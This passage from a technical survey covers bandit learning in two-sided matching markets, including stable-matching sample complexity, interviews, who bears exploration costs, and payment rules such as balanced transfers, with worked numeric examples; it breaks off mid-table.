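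Explore-then-commit needs less adapting when both sides are learning. While players rotate, each arm receives at most one proposal per round, so it doesn't have to choose between players and ends up with samples of all of them. Both sides form estimates from this rotation, and deferred acceptance then runs on those estimates. CA-ETC (Pagare and Ghosh, 2024) alternates between blocks of collision-free rotation and blocks in which participants use the resulting matching. In *Decentralized Two-Sided Bandit Learning in Matching Market*, Zhang and Fang (2024) proved regret on the order of log T for two-sided learning. Their method needs no special preference structure, and players don't have to see who won each arm. They also showed that players can still get their best stable matching when the arms are learning too.

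These rotations still require players to enter together and share a clock. The algorithm in *Decentralized Bandits without Global Clock for Dynamic Matching Market* requires neither, but its regret grows much faster, as described earlier.

### How to tell that a matching is stable

Low regret doesn't guarantee stability. Hosseini, Roy and Zhang (2024), in *Putting Gale & Shapley to Work*, give this example:

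| Player | Ranks arms | Arm | Ranks players |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | a1, a2, a3 | a1 | p2, p3, p1 |
| p2 | a2, a1, a3 | a2 | p1, p3, p2 |
| p3 | a1, a2, a3 | a3 | p1, p2, p3 |

The only stable matching pairs p1 with a2, p2 with a1 and p3 with a3. If p1 and p2 swap arms, both are better off and p3 is unaffected, so nobody has positive regret. But the new matching is unstable, because p3 prefers a1 to a3 and a1 prefers p3 to p1.

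Hosseini and colleagues therefore asked how many samples it takes to find a matching that is stable with probability at least 1 − δ, which is called the *sample complexity* of stable matching. This number matters most when participants want to settle on one partner. Pagare, Bandyopadhyay and Juneja (2025), in *Optimal Algorithms for Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, give the example of an employer on the freelance site Upwork who could extend a contract once confident they have found the right worker. Regret-minimising algorithms may instead keep switching partners.

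Participants don't need complete rankings to be confident that a matching is stable. A player can form a blocking pair only with an arm that is unmatched or prefers that player to its current match. So each player only needs to compare its own match with the arms that would take it. Suppose ten arms all rank ten players the same way. The top player has to compare its match with the nine other arms, the second player with eight, and so on down to the last player with none, for a total of 45 comparisons. Full rankings for all ten players would require ordering 450 pairs of arms.

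Deferred acceptance makes better use of this when the arms propose. In the earlier two-player market, where arms know their preferences, p1 might wrongly rank a2 above a1. If players then propose, p1 goes to a2 and p2 to a1, and both are accepted, which makes the matching unstable. If arms propose, a1 goes to p1 and a2 to p2. Each player accepts its only offer, so p1's error does no harm. Hosseini and colleagues proved that, for a class of markets with a single stable matching, any estimated preferences that lead to a stable matching when players propose also do so when arms propose.

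With N players and K arms, sampling every pair equally takes on the order of NK log(1/δ) / Δ² samples, ignoring smaller factors. In Hosseini and colleagues' adaptive method, arms propose and players discard the worse arms. This replaces NK with roughly the number of pairs in which the arm prefers the player to its own match. That number is 45 instead of 100 in the market of ten, and zero if every arm has a different favourite player. As before, having arms propose gives players their worst stable match when there is more than one stable matching.

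### The best way to divide the samples

Pagare and colleagues worked out the minimum number of samples, assuming a single stable matching. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of 1, their condition for telling a player's match m from a rival arm k becomes

$$\frac{n_m n_k}{n_m+n_k}\cdot\frac{\Delta_k^2}{2}\;\ge\;\log\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta},$$

where n_m and n_k are the numbers of samples and Δ_k is the difference in value. Samples of the match count toward every comparison, so it deserves more of them. In the cheapest allocation, n_m² equals the sum of n_k² over all the arms that could form a blocking pair with the player. With four such arms, all equally close in value, the player samples its match twice as often as each of the others. This takes only 10% fewer samples than an equal split among the five. Most of the saving comes from spending almost nothing on arms that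 would refuse the player anyway.

Their algorithm, Anchored Top-Two, repeatedly picks the comparison with the weakest evidence and samples whichever side of that comparison has fallen behind this allocation. When arms know their preferences, the algorithm reaches the theoretical minimum as δ approaches zero. When both sides of the market are learning, it came close to the minimum in experiments, but Pagare and colleagues have no proof for that case.

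Two-sided uncertainty adds comparisons to learn, but some of them can be skipped. A pair blocks a matching only if *both* members want to switch, so strong evidence that either one prefers its current match is enough to rule the pair out.

Finding the stable matching that is best for the players can take more information than finding any stable matching. *Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching for Two-Sided Markets Under Uncertainty* (2025) studies how to find the best one in markets where only the players are learning. The platform may try any matching, even one that is probably unstable. This avoids the earlier problem, in which p3 kept overrating a1 because the platform never let it sample a1. But participants may spend the learning period with partners they would want to leave.

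*Probably Correct Optimal Stable Matching under Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Athanasopoulos, George and Dimitrakakis, 2026) extends the goal to markets where both sides are learning. Suppose a1 prefers p1 and a2 prefers p2, but the players' preferences are unknown. Matching p1 with a1 and p2 with a2 is stable whatever the players prefer, but it may not be the best stable matching for them. If p1 prefers a2 and p2 prefers a1, swapping partners is also stable, and both players like it better. Learning that p1 prefers a1 rules out the swap, so p2's preference no longer matters.

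Two of the four comparisons in this market are enough to find the stable matching. If p1 and a1 are each other's first choice, every stable matching pairs them, which leaves p2 with a2. Suppose these two preferences each have a gap of 0.5, while p2's values for the two arms differ by only 0.01. Measuring difficulty by the two gaps that determine the matching, rather than by the smallest gap in the market, then makes the 1/Δ² factor 2,500 times smaller.

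Athanasopoulos and colleagues' algorithm stops as soon as it has settled enough comparisons to identify the players' best stable matching. The platform can check this efficiently using an earlier algorithm by Rastegari and colleagues. As in Basu's work, an admissible gap replaces the smallest gap, and a near-tie still slows learning if the matching depends on it. But Basu measured regret against each player's worst stable match, while Athanasopoulos and colleagues obtained a bound for the best one.

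### Interviews before a match

So far, participants have had to match in order to learn. Employers interview candidates, and people on dating sites read profiles before agreeing to meet. AI agents might do something similar through a cheap conversation before committing their users. Mirfakhar and colleagues add this step to the two-sided market. Each round goes as follows:

1. Each player interviews at least two arms. Every interview gives both participants a noisy sample of what the match would be worth to them, but no reward.
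2. The player proposes to one of the arms it has interviewed.
3. Each arm accepts the proposer it currently rates highest, or stays vacant. Matched participants receive their rewards.
4. When there is no central coordinator, players see which arms are vacant. In one version, they also see which arms have changed partners, but not who the partners are.

A player with only one interview would still have to give up a round to explore, because it can propose only where it has interviewed. With two interviews, it uses one on the arm it intends to propose to and the other to work through all the arms in turn. After t rounds it has about t/K samples of every arm, whether or not its proposals succeeded. The arms collect samples of every player in the same way.

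This is how regret can stop growing. If a player's best stable match is worth Δ more than some other arm, the chance that its averages have the two in the wrong order after t rounds is at most

$$4\,e^{-t\Delta^2/(2K)}.$$

With ten arms and a gap of 0.2, this is about 7% after 2,000 rounds and less than 0.02% after 5,000. Over any number of rounds, the expected number with that error is at most 8K/Δ², which is 2,000 in this example. Without interviews, a learner has to either stop sampling arms that look worse or keep losing reward by sampling them, and this tradeoff produces the log T. With interviews, the learner can keep sampling those arms without losing reward.

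A central coordinator can run deferred acceptance on the latest estimates every round and tell each player where to interview and propose. Without a coordinator, the arms need a rule for when to stay vacant. An arm stays vacant when a player it has rejected since its last vacancy now looks better than all its current proposers.

If players see only vacancies, they need to coordinate. They spend 3N² rounds finding a matching from their current estimates, then keep it until one of them notices a problem. That player sits out a round, and when the others see its arm vacant, everyone starts again. If players also see which arms have changed partners, they can act independently. Each avoids an arm that has rejected it until that arm changes partner or becomes vacant. In the table, a market is "structured" if every group of players and arms contains a pair who are each other's first choice within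 the group.

| Who chooses the interviews | Interviews per player | What players see | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central coordinator | 2 | Own results | NK² / Δ² |
| Players, in coordinated phases | 2 | Vacancies | N³K² / Δ² if structured, N⁴K² / Δ² in general |
| Players, independently | 2 if structured, 3 in general | Vacancies and changes of partner | N³K² / Δ² if structured, N⁵K⁴ / (εΔ²) in general |

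The first row measures regret against the players' best stable match, and the other rows measure it against their worst. In structured markets, these are the same match. Mirfakhar and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the order of NK / Δ², so the coordinator's bound can improve by at most a factor of K.

None of these bounds grows with T, but some are enormous. In the last row, ε is the chance of a long sequence of lucky random delays, as in conflict-avoiding UCB. With three players and three arms, 1/ε is about 10^209 even for the best choice of delay.

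The coordinator's bound is far smaller, but it still doesn't improve on the older bounds over any realistic period. Ignoring constants, NK² / Δ² is smaller than the K log T / Δ² bound for one-sided learning without interviews only when log T exceeds NK. With ten players and ten arms, T must be about 10^43 rounds. Upper bounds can be very loose, so this doesn't mean that interviews slow learning down. But the theorems are more informative about long-run behavior than about how much time interviews save in practice.

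The model also leaves out the cost of interviewing. Ten players with two interviews each per round would hold 20 million interviews over a million rounds. If each interview had even a small fixed cost, the total cost would grow in proportion to T, and players would have to decide when to stop interviewing, just as they do when exploring through matches. The model also assumes that every interview is as informative as a match, which is plausible for a paid trial task but less so for a short call.

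### Feedback that arrives during a relationship

Employers and workers often discover how well they suit each other only after months together. Zong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Match*, built a simulated labour market called Learn2Match to study this. Workers and firms have hidden profiles, and the value of a match depends on how the two profiles combine. At each step, unmatched participants can interview, and workers can propose to firms they have interviewed with. Either partner can end a match. Interviews are noisier than observations made during a match.

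A partner's observed qualities start at about half their true strength and rise toward full strength as the match continues. In the main experiments, they reach 95% of full strength after three steps. Rewards depend on these observed qualities, so a new match gives a smaller reward than an established one, which penalizes switching partners.

Zong and colleagues compared CA-ETC with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely when they have led to higher rewards. Each PPO agent learned its own policy for interviewing, proposing, accepting and leaving. The comparison used a small market with five workers and five firms over 200 steps, and a large one with 20 of each over 600 steps.

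In both markets, PPO had lower regret and higher total reward. Zong and colleagues also designed a small market to suit CA-ETC, with almost no noise and near-instant feedback, and PPO's regret there was still about half of CA-ETC's.

CA-ETC did better than PPO on *friction loss*, the value that would be lost by choosing a stable matching from participants' current beliefs instead of their true preferences. In the low-noise market, its total friction loss was close to zero, compared with about 400 for PPO. The PPO agents interviewed only a few counterparties and then stayed in promising matches for a long time, earning more but learning less about who else was available.

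Some of PPO's advantage probably comes from the set-up. The PPO agents had trained in many simulated markets before the test, while CA-ETC had to learn about each market from scratch. CA-ETC also records a match's value only when the match forms, when the observed qualities are at their weakest, and ignores what the partners discover later. Since rewards rise with time spent together, an agent that stays with its partner can do well even if it has learned little about which partner is best. A fairer test would compare PPO with a bandit algorithm that keeps updating its estimates during a match and accounts for what agents lose by switching.

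## Who bears the cost of exploration

A participant that tries an unfamiliar partner may give up some reward, and it may also take that partner away from someone else. The effect of one participant's learning on another is an *exploration externality*, and it can be much larger than the learner's own loss. In the two-player market where p1 barely preferred a1, p2 lost a hundred times as much as p1 did because of p1's uncertainty.

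A platform can prevent collisions, but it can't prevent the losses that one player's exploration causes others. If every arm already has a player, p1 can sample a new arm only if that arm's current player moves. That player then needs another arm, and taking one may displace a third player. *Exact Regret Frontiers and Externality Scheduling in Centralized Serial-Dictatorship Bandits* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) works out how large these losses have to be and how far a platform can shift them from one player to another.

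### How much a platform has to explore

The market is a serial dictatorship, as when an employer assigns shifts by seniority. The platform knows the players' order but not how much they value each arm. In each round it gives every player a different arm and sees all the rewards, which have a standard deviation of 1. In the stable matching, p1 gets its favourite arm, p2 gets its favourite of the rest, and so on down the order.

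Some values don't matter. If p1 is going to keep a1, the platform has no need to know what a1 is worth to p2. It only has to compare each player's stable match with the arms that no higher-ranked player holds. Xu and colleagues proved that if such an arm is worth Δ less to the player than its stable match, the platform must in the long run try the pair at least

$$\frac{2}{\Delta^2}\log T$$

times. This *exploration quota* applies to any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of T in every market of this kind.

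The quota comes from applying Lai and Robbins's two-case comparison to a single pair. In the second case, the arm is worth slightly more to the player than the player's stable match, which changes the right matching. Only rounds that pair this player with this arm help tell the two cases apart. With this amount of noise, each such round adds Δ²/2 on average to the log odds in favour of the true market. To bring the chance of a mistake down to around 1/T, the platform needs log odds of about log T, so the quota is about 2 log T/Δ² rounds.

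Filling all the quotas is also enough. In any market with a different stable matching, the first player in the priority order whose match changes must value its new arm more than its old one. The new arm's value in that market must therefore differ from its true value by more than Δ, so the samples from that one quota are enough to rule the market out.

A player loses Δ on each sample, so it loses (2/Δ) log T over a quota. A displaced player's loss depends on its own values. In the two-player market, p1's gap was 0.01 and p2 lost 1 whenever p1 took a2. The quota is 20,000 log T rounds, over which p1 loses 200 log T and p2 loses 20,000 log T. The platform can't reduce p2's loss, because with two players and two arms there is only one other way to match everyone.

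### Two schedules that fill the same quotas

With three players, the platform has a choice. Xu and colleagues' example has priority order p1, p2, p3 and these values:

| | a1 | a2 | a3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| p2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| p3 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |

Each player's favourite is the arm with its own number, so the stable matching gives every player its first choice. Player p1's quotas are (2/0.1²) log T = 200 log T samples of a2 and (2/1²) log T = 2 log T samples of a3. Player p2's quota is 200 log T samples of a3. When T is a million rounds, log T is about 13.8, so a quota of 200 log T is roughly 2,800 rounds. Player p3 has no quota because it takes whichever arm is left.

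Apart from the stable matching, there are five ways to match everyone. The last two columns give the number of rounds, again multiplied by log T, that two schedules spend on each of these five matchings. Xu and colleagues call the two extremes the parallel end and the protective end.

| Arms of p1, p2, p3 | Loss per round to p1, p2, p3 | Counts toward | Parallel | Protective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
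| a2, a3, a1 | 0.1, 0.1, 1 | p1 with a2, p2 with a3 | 200 | 0 |
| a3, a2, a1 | 1, 0, 1 | p1 with a3 | 2 | 0 |
| a2, a1, a3 | 0.1, 1, 0 | p1 with a2 | 0 | 200 |
| a1, a3, a2 | 0, 0.1, 0.01 | p2 with a3 | 0 | 200 |
| a3, a1, a2 | 1, 1, 0.01 | p1 with a3 | 0 | 2 |

The parallel schedule fills both large quotas at once. While p1 samples a2, the displaced p2 samples a3, and p3 has to take a1, which is worth nothing to it. The protective schedule fills them one after the other. First p1 samples a2 while p2 waits on a1 and p3 keeps its favourite. Then p2 samples a3 while p3 takes a2, which it likes almost as much.

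Multiplying rounds by losses gives each player's *regret coefficient*, the number that multiplies log T in its long-run regret:

| Player | Parallel | Protective |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | 200 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 22 | 200 × 0.1 + 200 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 22 |
| p2 | 200 × 0.1 + 2 × 0 = 20 | 200 × 1 + 200 × 0.1 + 2 × 1 = 222 |
| p3 | 200 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 202 | 200 × 0 + 200 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.01 = 2.02 |

Both schedules fill the same quotas, so the platform learns the same things about the comparisons that matter. But p3 loses 202 under the parallel schedule, even though the platform had nothing to learn about its preferences, and loses less than anyone else under the protective one.

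Player p1's regret is 22 either way. It can hold only one arm at a time, so it fills its two quotas in separate rounds, for a total regret of 2/0.1 + 2/1. Its regret is also 22 under every *efficient* schedule, meaning one where no player's regret can fall without another's rising. Suppose a schedule made p1 sample a2 more often than necessary. In those extra rounds, p2 or p3 would hold a1, which is worth 0 to both of them. If that player swapped arms with p1, p1 would gain and nobody would lose, so the schedule wasn't efficient.

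The platform's choice is therefore how to split regret between p2 and p3. Efficient schedules cover the whole range between the two extremes, and each unit of regret the platform takes off p2 adds 0.99 to p3. Their regret would be equal at about 111 each. Xu and colleagues extend the result about p1 to larger markets in which players have different favourites and the top player's arm is everyone else's least favourite. Without that last condition, a platform might be able to reduce a low-ranked player's regret by lending it the top player's arm, which would increase the top player's regret.

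A platform that only minimises total regret would choose the parallel schedule, because its total is 244 rather than 246.02. That schedule lowers total regret by less than 1% and leaves p3 with 83% of it. If the platform weighted p3's regret just over 1% more than p2's, it would choose the other schedule.

Ordinary learning rules also tend to leave p3 with most of the regret. Xu and colleagues simulated a platform where players choose in priority order, each taking the free arm with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB). After 10 million rounds, the average regret coefficients for p1, p2 and p3, estimated by dividing regret by a number slightly larger than log T, were 27.8, 32.9 and 252.4. The players ended up exploring in parallel, because p2 tends to try a3 whenever p1 is trying a2. Total regret averaged 28% above the theoretical total of 244, the same as for a practical version of Xu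 and colleagues' own method, which estimates the gaps, computes a schedule and follows it. But their method can also aim for a chosen division of regret between p2 and p3, which the UCB rule can't do.

These coefficients describe the very long run, and the simulated version of the method has no proven guarantee. The theory also assumes that every player has a different favourite, so exploration can't give any player a better match than its stable one.

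### When a low rank is an advantage

That changes when players want the same arms. Liu and colleagues simulated their UCB platform with 20 players and 20 arms. All players ranked the arms in the same order, all arms ranked the players in the same order, and consecutive arms differed in value by 0.1. The stable matching gives the top player the best arm and the 20th player the worst. The top player had positive regret, and the 20th had negative regret.

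The 20th player benefits from other players' mistakes. Suppose p1 overrates the worst arm and takes it for a round, while everyone else ranks the arms correctly. Then p2 gets the best arm, p3 gets the second-best, and so on down to the 20th player, who gets the 19th-best. p1 loses 1.9 and the other 19 players gain 0.1 each, so the total reward is unchanged, as it was in Das and Kamenica's dating market when everyone had a date.

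Players in the middle can also gain from the mistakes of players ranked above them, but they make mistakes of their own. Liu and colleagues' upper bound on regret reflects this. With these gaps, its main term is about 213 log T for the top player, rises to about 2,060 log T for the 14th, and falls to zero for the 20th because no arm is worse than that player's stable match. Actual regret can be far below these bounds.

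So low priority doesn't always mean higher regret. A player's regret depends on how often exploration moves it off its stable match and on how the arms it gets instead compare with that match. Priority affects how often the player has to move, but whether moving increases its regret depends on how it values the arms and on the schedule.

Suppose that p3 in the three-player example instead values a1 at 1, a2 at 0.99 and a3 at 0.9. Its stable match is still a3, and the quotas stay the same. But the parallel schedule now gives p3 its favourite arm in all 202 log T exploration rounds, gaining it 0.1 each time, so its regret coefficient falls from 202 to −20.2. Under the protective schedule the coefficient would be −18.18, so p2 and p3 now both prefer the parallel schedule.

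### Costs that fall on groups

Exploration can affect other people even when they aren't competing for anything. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) considers a service that can give every user the best option at once. One group can still be worse off because another is present, since the other group's data changes what the service explores.

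In their example, a navigation service sends drivers over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge, and the rest can use either. The service can choose a bridge only for these last drivers, who are one in 400 overall. The bridges are so similar that a UCB learner mostly sends these drivers over whichever one it has sampled less, which is the bottom bridge when the majority is present and the top bridge when the service has only minority drivers.

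The majority's presence raises the minority's regret from a constant to the order of √T if the top bridge is slightly better, and lowers it by just as much if the bottom bridge is better. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can get the better outcome in both cases, because the data aren't enough to determine reliably which bridge is better.

But the harm in this example is tiny. The bridges differ in value by 1/√T, which is 0.001 with a million drivers. About 2,500 of those drivers have a choice, so they can lose at most 2.5 units of reward in total. In *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, Baek and Farias (2021) add that the harm becomes negligible compared with log T if the difference in value stays fixed as the number of drivers grows. The other drivers then supply free data about both bridges, and in the long run the majority's presence can only help. Raghavan and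 colleagues also found that such harms nearly vanish when users' options vary enough at random. A service can then choose whatever looks best, since ordinary use already produces varied data.

Baek and Farias describe a more lasting problem. Suppose groups A and B share one option, worth 0, and each also has its own option, worth 0.5 for A and 0.7 for B. The values of the separate options are known, but the service has to learn that the shared one is worse. Each trial of the shared option loses 0.5 with someone from A and 0.7 with someone from B, so the policy that loses the least overall assigns essentially all the exploring to A.

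The quotas are the same as in the matching market. Learning alone, A would need (2/0.5²) log T = 8 log T trials and incur regret of 4 log T, while B would incur about 2.86 log T. When the service pools their data and minimises total regret, A still incurs 4 log T and B incurs almost none. Baek and Farias proved more generally that if one group's best option is worth less than every other group's, that group gains nothing from pooling under any policy that minimises total regret. Standard UCB-type rules are among these policies.

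### Dividing the cost by bargaining

To divide the regret from exploration more fairly, Baek and Farias use the *Nash bargaining solution*. A group's gain is how much lower its regret is than it would have been alone, and the solution is the division that maximises the product of the groups' gains. Nash showed in 1950 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, including that no group can do better without another doing worse, and that groups in identical positions are treated alike.

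In the example, group B would take on about a quarter of the trials. Group A's regret would fall from 4 log T to 2.98 log T, and group B's would rise from zero to 1.43 log T. Both would still do better than they would alone. Total regret would rise by about 10%, though it rose by only 4.7% in Baek and Farias's simulation of 3,000 rounds.

They also applied the method to records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose best dose varies greatly from person to person. With patients grouped by race, minimising total regret gave the three groups gains of 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6 over learning separately. Bargaining changed these to 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6. The smallest gain more than tripled, while the total gain fell by only 0.8%. With patients grouped by age, the total fell by about 6%. The loss was much larger in artificial examples where one group had access to every option and the others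 to only two each. In these, bargaining gave up a median of 33% of the total gain with three groups and 52% with fifty.

Who bears the regret also depends on what each party could expect without an agreement. Take the original three-player matching market and suppose that each player would otherwise learn alone. Player p3 would have to tell a3 from a2, a gap of only 0.01, and would have a regret coefficient of 2/0.01 + 2/1 = 202. Players p1 and p2 would each have a coefficient of 22. Since p1's coefficient is 22 under every efficient schedule anyway, only p2 and p3 have anything to bargain over. Maximising the product of their gains gives coefficients of 21 for p2 and about 201 for p3, which is almost the parallel schedule. If the starting point is instead each player's highest coefficient under an efficient schedule, 222 for p2 and 202 for p3, the result is 121 for p2 and 102 for p3.

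By the first standard, p3 has little reason to complain, because its low priority in the market spares it a demanding comparison that it would have to make if it were alone. By the second, the parallel schedule is as bad for p3 as any efficient schedule could be. Nash's conditions don't determine which starting point is right.

### Priority, information and regret

Sharing the cost of exploration doesn't remove inequality in *priority*, which would remain even if everyone knew every value. In Liu and colleagues' 20-player market, the last player's stable match is worth 1.9 less than the first player's. Regret doesn't measure this gap, so the last player can have negative regret and still earn far less than the first. Baek and Farias likewise treat unequal access to options as a separate problem from unfair exploration, because learning doesn't cause it.

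Participants can also differ in *access to information*. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2018) studies learners who face the same options without competing for them. A free rider, who watches another learner explore, can keep its regret below a constant, whereas regret usually grows as log T. If both value the options alike, seeing how often the other learner picks each one can be enough. When their tastes differ, as in most matching markets, the free rider needs to know the other learners' tastes and rewards. Priority can also affect access to information, since low-ranked players who collide more often collect samples more slowly.

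More information doesn't necessarily mean less regret. Under the parallel schedule, p3 gets 202 log T samples of a1, which are useless to it because a player in last place takes whatever is left. In Baek and Farias's example, groups A and B both benefit from the same pooled data, but A incurs nearly all the regret from collecting it. Giving A more access to data wouldn't help. B avoids that regret because the service already uses A's data to choose for B.

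## Payments, fairness and total welfare

A matching can be stable and still serve its participants badly. Hosseini and Zhang (2024), in *Bandit Learning in Matching Markets*, give a small market in which the arms' rewards count as well as the players':

| Pair | Value to the player | Value to the arm |
|---|---|---|
| p1 with a1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| p1 with a2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| p2 with a1 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| p2 with a2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

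Each player's favourite arm prefers the other player, so there are two stable matchings. If players propose, p1 gets a2 and p2 gets a1, for a total value of 3.3. If arms propose, p1 gets a1 and p2 gets a2, for a total of 4.0. The worst-off participant gets 0.4 in both matchings, but that participant is a2 in the first and p1 in the second. Stability depends only on how each participant ranks the other side, so it can't be used to decide which matching is better.

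Sometimes the only stable matching has a lower total value than another possible matching. *Learning Equilibria in Matching Markets from Bandit Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Wei and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one player and two arms. If the small quantity in the example is set to 0.01, the player values a1 at 0.01 and a2 at 0.02, while a1 values the player at 1 and a2 values it at 0.5. The player prefers a2, so they match for a total of 0.52, although a match with a1 would be worth 1.01. If payments were possible, a1 could pay the player a little over 0.51, enough to outbid a2 even if a2 offered its full 0.5, and still keep almost half of its own value.

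### Three kinds of loss

Welfare losses in these markets come from unmatched rounds, from poor matches during learning, and from bad matches that last.

When p1 and p2 both propose to a1 in the market above, a1 accepts p1, and p2 and a2 get nothing. This loses the 2.0 that p2 and a2 could have had together, which is half of the best possible total. Platforms and shared timetables prevent such losses.

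While participants are still learning, some may have the wrong partner even when everyone is matched. These mismatches don't always reduce total welfare, as in Das and Kamenica's dating market. Losses from mismatches become rarer as participants gather more data.

A lasting bad match can be unstable, like the one that left the second-best man with the worst woman, or it can be stable but have a lower total value than another stable matching. If the market above settles on the matching worth 3.3, it loses 0.7 per round compared with the other stable matching, or 7,000 over 10,000 rounds, even if everyone knows every value exactly. However, both players would be worse off if they switched to the matching with the higher total.

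### Four goals for one platform

Cen and Shah (2022), in *Regret, stability & fairness in matching markets with bandit learners*, ask whether a platform can avoid such lasting losses for both sides at once. In their model, players and arms are all learning. In each round, every participant reports its upper confidence bounds for all possible partners. The platform adjusts these reports for *costs*, such as fees or effort, and for *transfers*, which are payments between matched participants. It then runs deferred acceptance on the adjusted values. Cen and Shah set four goals:

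- **Stability:** in every round, the matching is stable under the adjusted reports.
- **Low regret:** every participant's optimal stable regret grows no faster than log T.
- **Fairness:** there are never some participants with low regret and others whose regret grows faster than log T.
- **High social welfare:** in every round, the total of the adjusted values is at least a fixed fraction of the largest total any matching could give.

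The fairness condition is weak. If the platform alternated between the two stable matchings in the market above, all four participants would miss their best stable match half the time. Everyone's optimal regret would therefore grow in proportion to T, but the outcome would still count as fair.

Without costs or transfers, no platform can guarantee all four goals. The same market shows why, although Cen and Shah's proof uses a larger one with three participants on each side. Any stable matching gives either both players or both arms their worst stable match, so someone's optimal regret must keep growing. This conflict doesn't come from learning, unlike the earlier case where p3's wrong ranking held back two other players. High total welfare isn't guaranteed either, because deferred acceptance ignores how strong preferences are. If a participant valued a partner it doesn't get a thousand times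 more, the matching would stay the same as long as the participant's ranking didn't change.

### Splitting the value of each match

Cen and Shah proved that suitable costs and transfers can achieve all four goals. Their main example is the *balanced transfer*. If x reports that a match with y is worth v(x, y), then x receives from y

$$\frac{v(y,x)-v(x,y)}{2}.$$

A negative amount means that x pays y. Either way, the partner who benefits more compensates the other, and each ends up with half of their combined value. Once everyone knows the values in the market above, a1 pays p1 0.6 and a2 pays p2 0.4:

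| Participant | Players propose, no payments | Arms propose, no payments | Balanced transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| p2 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| a1 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| a2 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Total | 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The rule removes the conflict because partners always get the same amount from their match. If there are no ties, the pair with the highest combined value are each other's favourites, so any stable matching must include them. The same argument applies to everyone who remains, so there is only one stable matching. Its total value is at least half the maximum.

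Participants can still learn when payments are added, because the two partners in a pair have always met equally often. Their reports therefore contain the same exploration bonus, and the two bonuses cancel in the payment. Cen and Shah's bound on everyone's regret is on the order of log T / Δ², multiplied by the size of one side and the square of the other. With payments, Δ is the difference between half the combined value of one match and half that of another. In this market the smallest such gap is 0.1, while the smallest gap in the original values, counting an unmatched round as 0, is 0.4. Payments therefore make the 1/Δ² factor 16 times larger.

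Payments also change the benchmark for regret. Player p2 could get 1.2 in its best stable match without payments and gets 1.0 with them, but its regret is zero because the benchmark is now 1.0. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee every player the value of its best stable match without payments, which would be impossible. The welfare guarantee applies to reported confidence bounds. Early in a run, exploration bonuses can be larger than the values themselves, so a guarantee of half the maximum reported total may ensure little actual reward.

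If a platform charges each participant the full value they report for their match, every match appears to be worth nothing after the charge. Nobody then has a reason to switch, so *every* matching is stable. Cen and Shah conclude that users who stay on a platform aren't necessarily happy with their matches.

They also prove that a fixed price for each arm can deliver stability, fairness and low regret, though not high welfare. If players' values lie between 0 and 1 and there are three players and three arms, the prices in their proof are 4, 2 and 0. The gaps between these prices outweigh any difference in taste, so all players prefer cheaper arms, which again leaves one stable matching. For matching to be worthwhile at these prices, every matched player must also receive a benefit of 4. If the platform paid for this, it would spend 12 per round on matches worth at most 3 in total to the players,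 which few platforms could afford.

### What the payments take for granted

The balanced transfer rewards participants for understating how much they want a match. Suppose p1 reports that a1 is worth 0 to it instead of 0.4. The matching stays the same, but a1 pays p1 0.8 instead of 0.6. This gains p1 0.2 per round at a1's expense, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. Without payments, a lone player who misreports to the UCB platform in a market with one stable matching can gain only on the order of log T in total.

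Cen and Shah leave truthful reporting to future work. They mention that the platform could collect average rewards and calculate the confidence bounds itself, but p1 could understate an average just as easily. Other researchers treat incentives as part of the learning problem. Mirfakhar and colleagues define incentive compatibility for participants on both sides who don't know the true preferences, holding everyone else's algorithm fixed. *Improved Bandits in Many-to-one Matching Markets with Incentive Compatibility* (2024) makes incentive compatibility a goal in markets where one arm can take several players.

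The platform must also express both sides' values in a common unit and enforce the payments. Cen and Shah note that transfers need not be money and could, for example, be distance travelled. But the balanced rule requires that whatever one partner gives up be worth exactly as much to the other, which is plausible for money but less so for distance.

Finally, the rule assumes that participants can't negotiate their own terms. Suppose the combined values are 1 for p1 with a1, 0.95 for p1 with a2, 0.95 for p2 with a1, and 0 for p2 with a2. The balanced transfer splits each pair's value evenly, so p1 and a1 match and get 0.5 each. The total value is 1, although matching p1 with a2 and p2 with a1 would give 1.9. p2 can't attract a1, because an even split would give a1 only 0.475. If p2 could offer a1 0.6, both would be better off. Jagadeesan and colleagues call Cen and Shah's version of stability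 weaker than the classical one because it doesn't allow for such offers.

### Learning prices along with matches

Jagadeesan and colleagues let the platform choose any payment between matched participants, following Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik's 1971 model. An outcome is stable if everyone does at least as well as they would unmatched and no pair could agree on a payment that leaves both better off. Shapley and Shubik showed that every stable outcome then has the highest possible total value, so stability no longer conflicts with total welfare.

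Stable outcomes can differ in how fairly they divide the surplus. In an example from Jagadeesan and colleagues, a client values work by Percy at 9 and work by Quinn at 12. The work costs Percy 5 and Quinn 10, so hiring Percy creates a surplus of 4 and hiring Quinn creates a surplus of 2. In any stable outcome, the client hires Percy at a price between 5 and 7. At 5, the client gets all of the surplus, and at 7, the client and Percy get 2 each.

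A platform that is still learning will make mistakes, and it needs a way to measure them. The obvious choice is the shortfall in total value, but this ignores prices. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead use *Subset Instability*:

$$I = \max_{S}\Big[W(S)-\sum_{x\in S}\text{payoff}(x)\Big].$$

Here S is any group of participants, and W(S) is the most its members could get in total by matching among themselves. The formula gives the largest gain any group could make by leaving, which is also the smallest total subsidy that would make the outcome stable.

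| Outcome | Client's payoff | Percy's payoff | Quinn's payoff | Shortfall in total | Subset Instability |
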